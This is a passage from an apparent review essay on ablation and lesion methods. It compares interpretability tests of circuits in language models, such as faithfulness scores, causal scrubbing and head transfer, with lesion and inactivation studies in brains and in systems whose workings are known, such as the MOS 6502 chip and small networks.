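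A shared benchmark can remove much of this variation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which supplies one fixed counterfactual input for each prompt. Entrants submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, and the organisers plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is closer to 0, the best score, for circuits that behave like the model.

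For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, a random circuit scored 0.75 on the second measure. Circuits from a gradient-based search scored 0.03 when the search used the benchmark's counterfactual inputs and 0.29 when it used mean activations. The organisers always evaluated with counterfactual inputs, so this difference would be expected if the ablation partly defines the circuit.

The two measures also favor different circuits. One combination of methods scored 0.03 on distance from the model and 2.43 on performance. These scores must come from different series of circuits, because faithfulness far above 1 is itself a large distance from the model. Fixed inputs make the methods comparable, but a researcher still has to decide whether to look for what makes the model succeed or to explain everything it does.

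### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests which parts belong to the circuit but gives little evidence about what each part does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, tests both. A hypothesis about a component implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the method swaps them and checks whether the model's performance is preserved.

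Take a network that reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component $A$ checks the first number, $B$ checks the second, $D$ combines the two results, and $C$ does not matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the activation of $A$ with its activation on another input whose first number also exceeds 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
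2. Replace the activation of $B$ with one from a different input whose second number exceeds 3.
3. Replace the activation of $C$ with one from any input at all.
4. Apply the same rule further back, so that the numbers which $A$ supposedly ignores also come from random inputs.

The method makes all these swaps in a single run and repeats this for many inputs. In their work on small networks, Chan and colleagues report the result as a share of normal performance, where 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers.

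They tried it on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their hypothesis, two heads check that the string opens correctly and contains equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. The model kept 88% of its normal performance when the hypothesis specified what the first two heads read, 84% when it specified what the third reads, and 72% when it specified both. In a two-layer language model built only from attention heads, their first hypothesis about induction heads recovered 35% of normal performance, and a revised one recovered 86%.

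The revision mostly worked by letting information through more pathways. A hypothesis that allows every pathway would recover 100% because it permits no informative swaps, so a high score means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns that the method can accept a vague hypothesis that has the same inputs and outputs as the true one. A commenter replied that this is harmless if researchers record exactly which parts of the network their hypothesis describes.

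Some wrong hypotheses pass even when they are specific:

- Two features that always occur together in the data permit the same swaps, as with the name and its position in the Mary and John prompts.
- A hypothesis can omit parts that oppose each other. Suppose that the heads in the hypothesis add 3 to the right name's logit, another head adds 1 and a negative name mover subtracts 1. Replacing the last two with their outputs from unrelated prompts removes both contributions, and the total stays at 3.
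- Swaps can reduce harmful noise. If two components add the same random error with a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of 4. Drawing the two activations from different inputs makes the errors independent and halves the variance, so the altered model may do better than it should.
- Gains on some inputs can hide losses on others if researchers look only at the average loss.

Checking the loss on each input exposes the last kind of failure. For the others, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary lower the hypothesis's score by adding true details to it. Neither approach can distinguish features that are perfectly correlated in the data. Separating them requires new inputs. The method also can't test a claim about a feature if no other input has exactly the same value of it, which often happens with continuous quantities.

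Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, later wrote that he still considered this the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but that the negative results had led the team to give up interpretability. He called the team's results on the indirect object task mediocre, and doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another commenter reported that hypotheses about networks trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well. This evidence fits the idea that explanations of small networks can pass the test, and that a circuit may have a good faithfulness score even when the account of what its parts do is poor.

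### The same circuit on other inputs and tasks

A circuit with a good score may still describe only the sentences on which researchers found it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits on one version of the indirect object task and tested them on others. It used a gradient-based search and circuits containing 5% of GPT-2 small's connections. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on them. Since the circuits were poor to begin with, the results are stronger evidence that this search works badly at this size than that the model uses a different mechanism for each version.

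Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, required a circuit to be consistent, meaning that most of its parts recur across examples of the same task, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. They studied six tasks, including addition, the indirect object task and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples.

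With attention heads and whole MLP layers as the units, 88.6% of a typical example's circuit consisted of such recurring components. Removing them usually did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same kind, although not for a task on Boolean logic. But removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Much of the overlap came from MLP layers, which made up almost the whole circuit in two of the models. Like the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, they may do work that every task needs. Most researchers would accept the comparison with random components as evidence of a circuit for the task, but it could not show this overlap because random components are a weak control for general-purpose ones.

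When the units were single neurons, only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit recurred, but removing the recurring neurons damaged their own task far more than removing other tasks' neurons did. A coarse circuit therefore mostly identified components that tasks share, while a single-neuron circuit missed most of what the model used on any one example.

A second search method, which estimates the same patching effects differently, found more specific circuits, with a gap of 5.4 points instead of 0.7. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both methods used the same models, examples and pairs of inputs, so a disagreement this large means that at least one of them must be estimating the effects badly.

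Inputs within one task can also depend on different parts of a model. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun ranked the connections in Gemma-2-2B by their estimated importance instead of selecting a fixed circuit. Grouping subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five families, such as sums with equally long numbers and sums whose first number is longer. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points over the same lengths in reverse order. Sun infers that the model has not learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

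The accuracy gap alone supports much of that inference. The number of families depends on the correlation cutoff, and a cutoff of 0.4 puts all 64 subtasks in one group, though a separate plot without a cutoff shows similar clusters. Gemma-2 also tokenizes numbers digit by digit, so changing the lengths of the numbers changes how many tokens there are and where the relevant digits appear. This could shift the ranking of connections even if the model followed the same procedure throughout. The study therefore shows that the importance of connections and accuracy vary together across inputs, but not that the variation in importance causes the errors.

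### Moving a head to another prompt

Instead of testing one circuit on new prompts, researchers can take a component's activation from one prompt and see whether it does the same job in another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied this test to heads that had already passed three others, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B adds or subtracts clock times:

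1. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question, so the heads are necessary.
2. A simple classifier could read the kind of question from such heads' activations with an accuracy of 77% to 91% in this model.
3. After an ablation of the leading head, restoring its own activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.
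4. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. But moving one from a prompt with the same operation as the receiving prompt raised the corresponding score by 1.338.

If the activation carried the instruction to add, the fourth test should have had a larger effect when the operations differed. The head evidently passes on something broader about the source prompt, which the three earlier tests did not reveal. It is the first head in the first layer, which can read only raw tokens, so it was unlikely to carry a computed choice of operation.

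None of the heads that Quirke tested this way transferred an operation cleanly. However, the full test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type, and transferring a few heads might not move an instruction spread over many components. As a check, the method recovered known function vectors, but only by writing them into prompts that didn't specify the task. In one of three training runs of a small model trained to add and subtract, it recovered a state that could override the prompt. The failures are therefore good evidence against calling these heads "the addition heads", but weak evidence that the models contain no transferable instruction.

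### Several circuits, one network

Even if a circuit is consistent, specific and perfectly faithful, another may do just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly with all other parts deleted.

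For each of the 85 circuits, Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to align them with the network's neurons, at least one for each algorithm, so that every interchange intervention gave the predicted result. Enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

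These counts exaggerate how much real explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 circuits may be others with harmless extra parts. They also scored circuits only on their answers and did not test completeness. Such a test could exclude circuits that omit a redundant route. Choosing the sparsest circuit still did not single out one explanation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can run the full count on a language model, so it is unknown whether the problem is as severe there.

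One answer is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, 85 circuits that predict the same answers are all usable explanations.

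The comparison with physics is imperfect because the two formulations agree on every experiment, whereas two circuits can agree on intact inputs but differ under intervention. An engineer can use any of the 85 circuits to predict the XOR network's answers, but their shared perfect score doesn't show whether another circuit would survive if the engineer deleted one to disable the behaviour.

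## Lesions and temporary inactivation in brains

For almost 200 years, scientists have inferred the functions of brain regions from the effects of damage. They met many of the problems described so far long before neural network researchers did, and they have some ways of detecting these problems that network researchers lack.

### Single and double dissociations

Patients with damage to Broca's area, in the frontal lobe, have trouble producing speech. If they still understand speech normally, neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation, meaning that a lesion impairs one function and spares another. This pattern is weak evidence that the area specialises in speech production, because general damage might affect the harder of two tasks first.

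In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber described a stronger pattern, the double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs function A but not function B, and a lesion elsewhere impairs B but not A. For example, damage to Wernicke's area impairs the understanding of speech more than its production, and a double dissociation would also require a lesion elsewhere with the opposite effect. Task difficulty can't explain both results, since production can't be both harder and easier than understanding. Li and Subramani's specificity test for circuits uses the same logic.

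Researchers usually conclude from a double dissociation that the two functions are independent and that each depends on its own region. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, many neuropsychologists think this conclusion assumes that the mind consists of separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) points out that double dissociations can appear in distributed networks without such modules, including simulated ones.

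Patients also make poor experimental subjects. Bell and Bultitude (2018) list the main reasons in their review *Methods matter*. Strokes follow blood vessels rather than the borders between brain regions, so they almost never damage only the area of interest. Patients are often old or have other illnesses. Researchers usually test them days to years after the injury, when the rest of the brain may have reorganised. Animal experiments avoid most of these problems, but their results depend on how the experimenter interferes with the brain.

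### Damage to neighbouring tissue

The patient known as HM lost most of his ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus and amygdala. To find out which structure mattered, Mortimer Mishkin trained monkeys to recognise objects and then removed the hippocampus, the amygdala, or both. Removing either one caused a mild deficit, while removing both caused a severe one. This looks like redundancy, as with the name mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small.

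But Mishkin had removed the tissue by suction, which also damaged the cortex next to these structures. Later experiments showed that removing this cortex alone caused similar deficits. Other researchers then destroyed the hippocampus and amygdala with a toxin that kills neurons but spares the fibres passing between them, and the monkeys had no deficit. The larger deficit after joint removal was therefore not evidence that each structure can compensate for the loss of the other.

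Research on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, followed a similar course. Monkeys that lost it by suction were slow to learn when a reward moved from one object to another, and they responded abnormally to frightening things. Monkeys that lost it to the toxin had neither deficit. Peter Rudebeck and colleagues then used suction on a small part of the region, chosen to cut the fibres passing through, and reproduced both deficits. The suction lesions were therefore fat-handed interventions on the orbitofrontal cortex. However, both the suction and toxin groups failed to lower their preference for a food they had just eaten their fill of, which is much better evidence about what the region itself does.

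### Silencing a region or removing it

Permanent lesions also give the brain time to compensate. The frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each drive saccades, the rapid eye movements that shift the gaze, and both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Monkeys have only temporary trouble making saccades after losing one of these regions, but lasting trouble after losing both. By the logic of the OR gate, either region alone seems to be enough to produce saccades.

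Temporarily inactivating the superior colliculus gave a different result. Researchers silenced it with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and stimulated the frontal eye field with an electric current, which normally triggers a saccade. If the frontal eye field could trigger saccades independently of the colliculus, silencing the colliculus should not have affected them. Instead, the current triggered saccades in only about half of the cases, and those landed less consistently than normal. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the frontal eye field can replace the colliculus, but only after a delay. Because the current bypasses whatever normally prepares a saccade, the experiment shows more about what the frontal route can do by itself than about how monkeys usually look around.

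Temporary silencing can also mislead, even though it leaves no time for compensation. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and then silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons. The drugged rats performed very badly, but rats that had permanently lost the motor cortex could still do the task when tested 5 to 10 days later. The researchers later removed the motor cortex of one of their own drugged rats, and it then performed normally.

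They found the reason in zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. A small forebrain region called Nif sends signals to HVC, the region that controls the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. The researchers silenced Nif in five other birds with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song was as unstructured as a young bird's babbling and resembled that of birds without HVC. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, which rules out the explanation that the drug had leaked into HVC.

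To see what happened in the hours after a lesion, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side. In the four birds whose Nif they mostly destroyed, HVC's activity between songs collapsed and then recovered over several hours. Its activity during song was also abnormal at first and returned to its former pattern over the following days, along with the song. The more of Nif a lesion destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed.

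Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons gradually became easier to excite after losing a steady source of excitation. In a simulation, a chain of neurons that lost this input often stopped partway through the song or ran slowly until its neurons adjusted. Real birds also broke off their songs and sang more slowly after the lesion. The simulation does not rule out other mechanisms, but relearning is unlikely because the song recovered its original form without practice.

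### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues use these results to distinguish two roles. A region is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the region's activity at that moment but the region supplies no essential information. It is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, though it probably has an instructive role in song learning.

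The component that always outputs 5, from the discussion of replacement values, is purely permissive. Zeroing it destroys the output, while mean ablation shows that it carries no information. Inactivation with muscimol corresponds to zero ablation. In the days after a lesion, downstream neurons make up for the missing level of input, so the effect is roughly that of mean ablation. The comparison is loose, since a permissive input may vary over time.

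Otchy's results leave open whether HVC recovered by itself or another input replaced Nif. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif, two other forebrain regions that excite HVC, and a fourth region in the same birds. The song got worse for a while and then returned to its earlier form, so the recovery did not depend on one of the three inputs replacing another.

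HVC's remaining major input comes from a part of the thalamus called Uva. When Trusel and colleagues silenced Uva in the middle of a song phrase, the birds finished the phrase but were less likely to start another. Uva is needed for starting the phrase, but it seems not to direct the sequence of syllables. Earlier researchers had concluded that it did, because electrical stimulation there stopped the song between syllables. Trusel and colleagues stopped the song in 91% of trials when they activated Uva and the thalamus around it, but in about 1% when they activated only the Uva neurons that project to HVC. The broad stimulation also made the birds pause and blink when they weren't singing, so it probably startled them.

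Behavior can recover without the circuit returning to its former state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds with many of HVC's inhibitory neurons permanently muted. Their song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the original, although some of HVC's activity between songs remained abnormal.

### An experiment to separate the roles

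Recovery after a lesion cannot show by itself that a region was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that other circuits could also take over from an instructive region. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They studied the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. Light shone on the brain suppressed V1's neurons, which the researchers had genetically altered to respond to it. The experiment had three stages:

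1. The light was on during a third of the trials, at random, for six days. The mice needed much higher contrast on those trials, so V1 mattered, but this could have been in either role.
2. The light stayed on throughout every session for six days. The mice largely recovered. Either the areas downstream had readjusted, or the mice had learned to use another source of visual information.
3. The light was again on during only a third of the trials. If the downstream areas no longer needed V1's activity, silencing it should have had little effect.

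In the last stage, the deficit returned on the first day. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive and the default source for this task, and that mice use another source only when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

The conclusion is plausible but depends on ruling out a downstream area that readjusts repeatedly. Such an area would recover during constant silencing, return to normal between sessions, and be vulnerable again in the last stage. Quintana and colleagues reply that performance should then have dropped at the start of each session of constant silencing, and it did not. But they checked the first fifth of each session, about 11 minutes, so they could have missed a faster readjustment. The evidence against a faster readjustment is that the mice did not recover within half a session when constant silencing was first introduced.

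The paper's text and one figure caption are also inconsistent about whether the mice had recovered on the first full day of constant silencing, though they had recovered by the sixth day. The light lowered V1's activity by about 76%, so the mice might have learned to use what was left rather than the "alternative circuits" that Quintana and colleagues infer.

### A lesion that reverses a lesion

In 1966, James Sprague reported that a second lesion could partly restore a function lost to a first. He removed a large part of the visual cortex on one side of a cat's brain, and the cat stopped responding to things on the opposite side of its visual field. He then removed the superior colliculus on the side with the intact visual cortex, and the cat began to respond to them again. Cutting the connection between the two colliculi also restored the cat's responses.

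Other researchers have since found similar effects in cats and rats. Human cases are rare, but *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* cites one. After damage to the right parietal lobe, the patient ignored the left side of space until a second lesion near the left frontal eye field reversed the problem.

The usual explanation is rivalry. Each colliculus turns the animal towards the opposite side and inhibits the other colliculus, while the cortex on its own side supports it. A toy model shows how this could produce Sprague's result. Let $L$ and $R$ be the activity of the left and right colliculus. Each receives 1 from the eyes and 1 from the cortex on its side, and each loses half of the other's activity:

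$$L = \max\left(0,\ 1 + c_L - \tfrac12 R\right), \qquad R = \max\left(0,\ 1 + c_R - \tfrac12 L\right),$$

where $c_L$ and $c_R$ are 1 if the cortex on that side is intact and 0 if it is gone.

| Removed | Turning to the right ($L$) | Turning to the left ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Left cortex | 0 | 2 |
| Right cortex | 2 | 0 |
| Left cortex and right colliculus | 1 | 0 |
| Both cortices | 0.67 | 0.67 |

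In the model, the animal can turn right without its left cortex, as long as the right colliculus is not suppressing the left one. But the two single cortical lesions form a perfect double dissociation, so a neuropsychologist would conclude that turning right depends on the left cortex and turning left on the right cortex. The model also shows why a second cortical lesion can help, as researchers have found in cats after inactivating the cortex on both sides.

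Hilgetag, Kötter and Young (1999) treat competition between the hemispheres as central in *Inter-hemispheric competition of sub-cortical structures is a crucial mechanism*. *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference for imputing function* reports models that reproduced the experimental effects, and uses them to explain why neither single nor double dissociations give reliable conclusions. Researchers in this line of work propose measuring more combinations of lesions. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) recovered which structures contributed to which functions in a simple simulated network from lesion effects alone.

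Real patients never provide every combination of lesions. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, wanted to compute Shapley values for eight regions in each half of the brain, which requires scores for $2^8 = 256$ lesion patterns per side. They had only 148 stroke patients across both sides, so they trained a model to predict the missing scores. A linear model worked best, but it gives each region a fixed weight, so it can capture little of an interaction like the Sprague effect. Such interactions are the main reason for studying combinations of lesions.

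The rivalry explanation has also failed a test in monkeys. *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* (2026) reports that silencing the relay from the eyes to the visual cortex also stopped the colliculus on that side from responding to visual stimuli. If the opposite colliculus had been suppressing those responses, silencing it too should have restored them, but it did not. The study measured neurons in monkeys during temporary inactivation, whereas Sprague observed the behaviour of cats with permanent lesions, so the result limits how far the explanation extends but does not refute it for cats.

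*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* also found paradoxical effects in a small artificial network that chooses actions, and suggests that they may come from a simple and very common pattern of connections. One connection excited the output for "no action", and a feedback loop limited that output. Lesioning single connections showed that the loop was important, but only lesioning many combinations of connections revealed the harmful connection that the loop opposed.

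### The dispute over lesion network mapping

Lesions in very different places can cause the same symptom, perhaps because they disrupt the same network. Researchers use lesion network mapping to look for that network. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, they use a map of the connections in healthy brains to look up which regions each patient's lesion would normally be connected to, without measuring the patient's own connections. They then combine the results from all patients with the condition.

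In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) re-examined data from many lesion network mapping studies and found that the networks for conditions as different as addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy looked very similar. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the map for any condition will eventually converge on nearly the same one.

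A simplified version shows why. Let row $C_i$ of a matrix contain the strength of region $i$'s connections to every other region in healthy brains. If patient $k$ has a lesion in region $i_k$, the map for $n$ patients is roughly

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{i_k}.$$

As the lesions become more widely scattered, $m$ approaches the average row of $C$. That row depends only on the healthy connections, not on the symptom, and its values are highest for the best-connected regions.

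Shan Siddiqi, who has co-authored more than 30 papers using the method, had similar doubts early on but became convinced that the results were real, according to The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. He and his colleagues have completed clinical trials that used the method to choose targets for treating anxiety and depression. Other defenders accept that the maps reproduce general features of the brain's connections but consider those features biologically meaningful and clinically useful. They recommend stricter comparisons with chance.

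Several disorders might really involve the same well-connected regions, so similar maps do not prove that the method is wrong. But a map that would look much the same for randomly placed lesions is no evidence about a particular disorder. The relevant control is therefore a map made from randomly placed lesions, like Kousar and Zia's shuffled vectors. Successful treatment would also be weak evidence unless stimulating a different region worked less well. Wang and Veitch's successful edits were weak evidence about the heads they edited for the same reason.

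### Brains and networks as experimental objects

Artificial networks remove most of the practical obstacles in these experiments.

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Drugs spread, suction cuts fibres, and light leaves some neurons active | The researcher changes exactly the chosen numbers |
| Reversal | Drugs can take hours to wear off, and lesions are permanent | The next run starts from the intact network |
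| Repetition | The animal may have learned or adapted since the last trial | The same input and intervention give the same output |
| Recording | A few sites in a few animals | Every activation |
| Combinations of lesions | A few per study | Any combination, though there are too many to try them all |
| Change after damage | Neurons readjust, connections regrow and the animal relearns | The weights stay fixed during a run |

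It is partly a disadvantage that a network's weights stay fixed after an ablation, because the researcher sees only the equivalent of the first minutes after a muscimol injection. Otchy and colleagues inferred that Nif was permissive from the recovery of HVC, and an ablated network shows no such recovery. Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation gives some of the same information immediately. Retraining the network without the component is closer to a permanent lesion, but a recovery could then mean that the network had learned a new method. Quintana and colleagues had to resolve the same ambiguity in mice. Their three-stage design has no equivalent in a network with fixed weights, because constant and intermittent silencing would give identical results on the same input.

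Damage to one part of a brain or neural network can also affect distant parts. Neurologists have called this diaschisis since Constantin von Monakow introduced the term in 1914. In a transformer, any change to the residual stream can affect every later component. Redundancy complicates both kinds of experiment too, although language models compensate for an ablation within the same run, whereas the monkeys took time to recover their saccades.

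The effect of removing a component also depends on the task, in both brains and neural networks. Slonina and colleagues describe experiments in which animals had to tell a rising tone from a falling one after losing the auditory cortex. The animals did very badly when both tones covered exactly the same frequencies. They had little trouble when the frequencies overlapped only partly, because they could recognise the tones by their first and last frequencies without working out the direction. The effect also varies by species. Rats and mice locate sounds about as well without the auditory cortex, while cats and monkeys are severely impaired. Similarly, if ablating an attention head in one model has no effect on one set of prompts, the model may be able to solve those prompts by a simpler route.

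## Lesion tests on systems whose workings are known

In most experiments on brains and language models, nobody knows the right answer, so a wrong conclusion can go unnoticed for years. Researchers can check a method by applying it to a system whose mechanism they already know and seeing whether its conclusions match.

### Removing transistors from a chip

*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2016) applies lesion tests to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had reconstructed a nearly identical chip from microscope images, which let researchers simulate every transistor. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes a stored number or communicates with the outside. It does arithmetic with adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

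Jonas and Kording used three video games as the behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games. Some of these stopped just one, which suggests that there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

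Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to parts such as adders, which do the same simple job for any program. A game presumably fails without a particular transistor because its opening instructions use it and those of the other two games do not. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs among these three games might also be necessary for a fourth. Similarly, the 1,565 transistors that could be removed without harm aren't necessarily spare, because other programs, or later stages of the same games, might use them.

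Donkey Kong doesn't start without the transistor, but it is a mistake to infer the transistor's function from what stops working when it is removed.

One reply is that games are the wrong behaviour to test, because each uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. For example, one could compare a program that only adds with one that only copies numbers. Transistors needed only for adding would probably belong to the adder, while those needed for both programs would include the ones that fetch and decode instructions. But choosing these programs requires knowing that the chip adds and copies, which is part of what the experiment was meant to discover.

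Jonas and Kording add that it is extremely difficult, or impossible, to find behaviours that require only one aspect of the brain. Isolating a behaviour is easier in language models because researchers can write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Even so, Li and Subramani found that tasks as different as addition and science questions relied on many of the same components.

Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that the five they plotted had no direct connection to its brightness.

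### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation is supposed to be stronger evidence than a single lesion. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this idea on small networks that had no separate modules for their two tasks. A typical network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. It learned to copy a string of 8 bits, except that it had to flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. The table shows the errors after different kinds of damage.

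| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cut one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cut a different input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation within one network. A neuropsychologist who saw only the errors would infer that one system handles the rule and another handles the exceptions.

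Bullinaria and Chater found dissociations even in untrained networks. They examined the errors of networks with random weights, and 806 of 10,000 cases showed a difference between the two groups that should occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That is about eight times as many cases as expected. The exceptions share their first four bits, so a random network probably tends to get many of them right or wrong together. When a parity rule defined the two groups instead, dissociations were much rarer than chance predicts. The task can therefore make a double dissociation more or less likely.

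Bullinaria and Chater doubted that the effect would survive in larger networks. Theirs had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but removing a single unit could still do great damage, so the computation was not fully distributed. They did not test larger networks, but argued from an example with two modules of 100 units each and 200 other units. A lesion of 10 random units misses a given module about 5% of the time, but a lesion of 50 random units misses it less than once in a million times. Large random lesions would therefore almost never damage one module and spare the other.

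This argument also means that the absence of double dissociations in a large network is no evidence against modules. The argument doesn't apply when researchers choose which components to ablate, because they can try thousands of lesions and report the most selective pair, which makes a misleading dissociation easier to find.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, compared the effects of lesions with what the units had learned. They trained 20 networks on the same rule and exceptions, then removed each of the 16 hidden units one at a time. In an average network, removing a unit hurt performance on the exceptions more for about 5 units and performance on the rule more for about 4. Removing any of the others affected both about equally or had no effect. In the network they describe in detail, the units whose removal mainly hurt the exceptions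 did respond to the exceptions, and those whose removal mainly hurt the rule mostly responded to single input bits. The networks had developed specialised units without anyone building them in, and Medler and colleagues conclude that a double dissociation requires some specialisation of this kind.

But the lesions did not always show what a unit was specialised for. Another network judged logical arguments built on "if … then", "or" or "not both". Removing one hidden unit caused 96 errors on each of two kinds of "if … then" problem and none on the others, so the unit seemed to handle only "if … then", but its activity showed that it also responded to "not both". Removing a different unit, which specialised in "not both", caused 192 errors on those problems. That second unit could probably handle them by itself, which would hide the first unit's contribution.

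Backups can also create a double dissociation where there is no specialisation. Chater, in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?*, gives the example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can't write but can pick fruit with the left, while someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the right hand and the legs, but each has a workaround for only one of the injuries. Two attention heads that contribute equally to two behaviours could produce the same pattern if one had a backup only for the first behaviour and the other only for the second.

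### Lesioning an arcade player in every combination

The network in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* had 19 neurons and 51 connections and played Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the connections and their weights, so although the network's makers knew every weight, they still had to work out how it played.

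They first removed one element at a time and ran 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. Removing either of two input neurons did more damage than removing any other neuron. Neuron 0, which stands for the action "do nothing", hardly seemed to matter, but the most damaging connection to remove was the one from neuron 0 to itself.

| Removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections | Little |
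| Only the connection from neuron 0 to itself | The largest drop for any single element |
| Only the connection from input −4 to neuron 0 | No particular change |
| Both connections | Score restored |

Removing the loop, which counteracts the excitation from input −4, makes the player freeze because "do nothing" wins over the other actions. Removing neuron 0 only takes away the player's option of doing nothing.

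The researchers then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 was now the most important, and they traced its importance to the loop. Input −4 received a large negative value, which they traced to its connection to neuron 0. Using single lesions, they had instead identified neurons −5 and 4 as the ones that hindered play.

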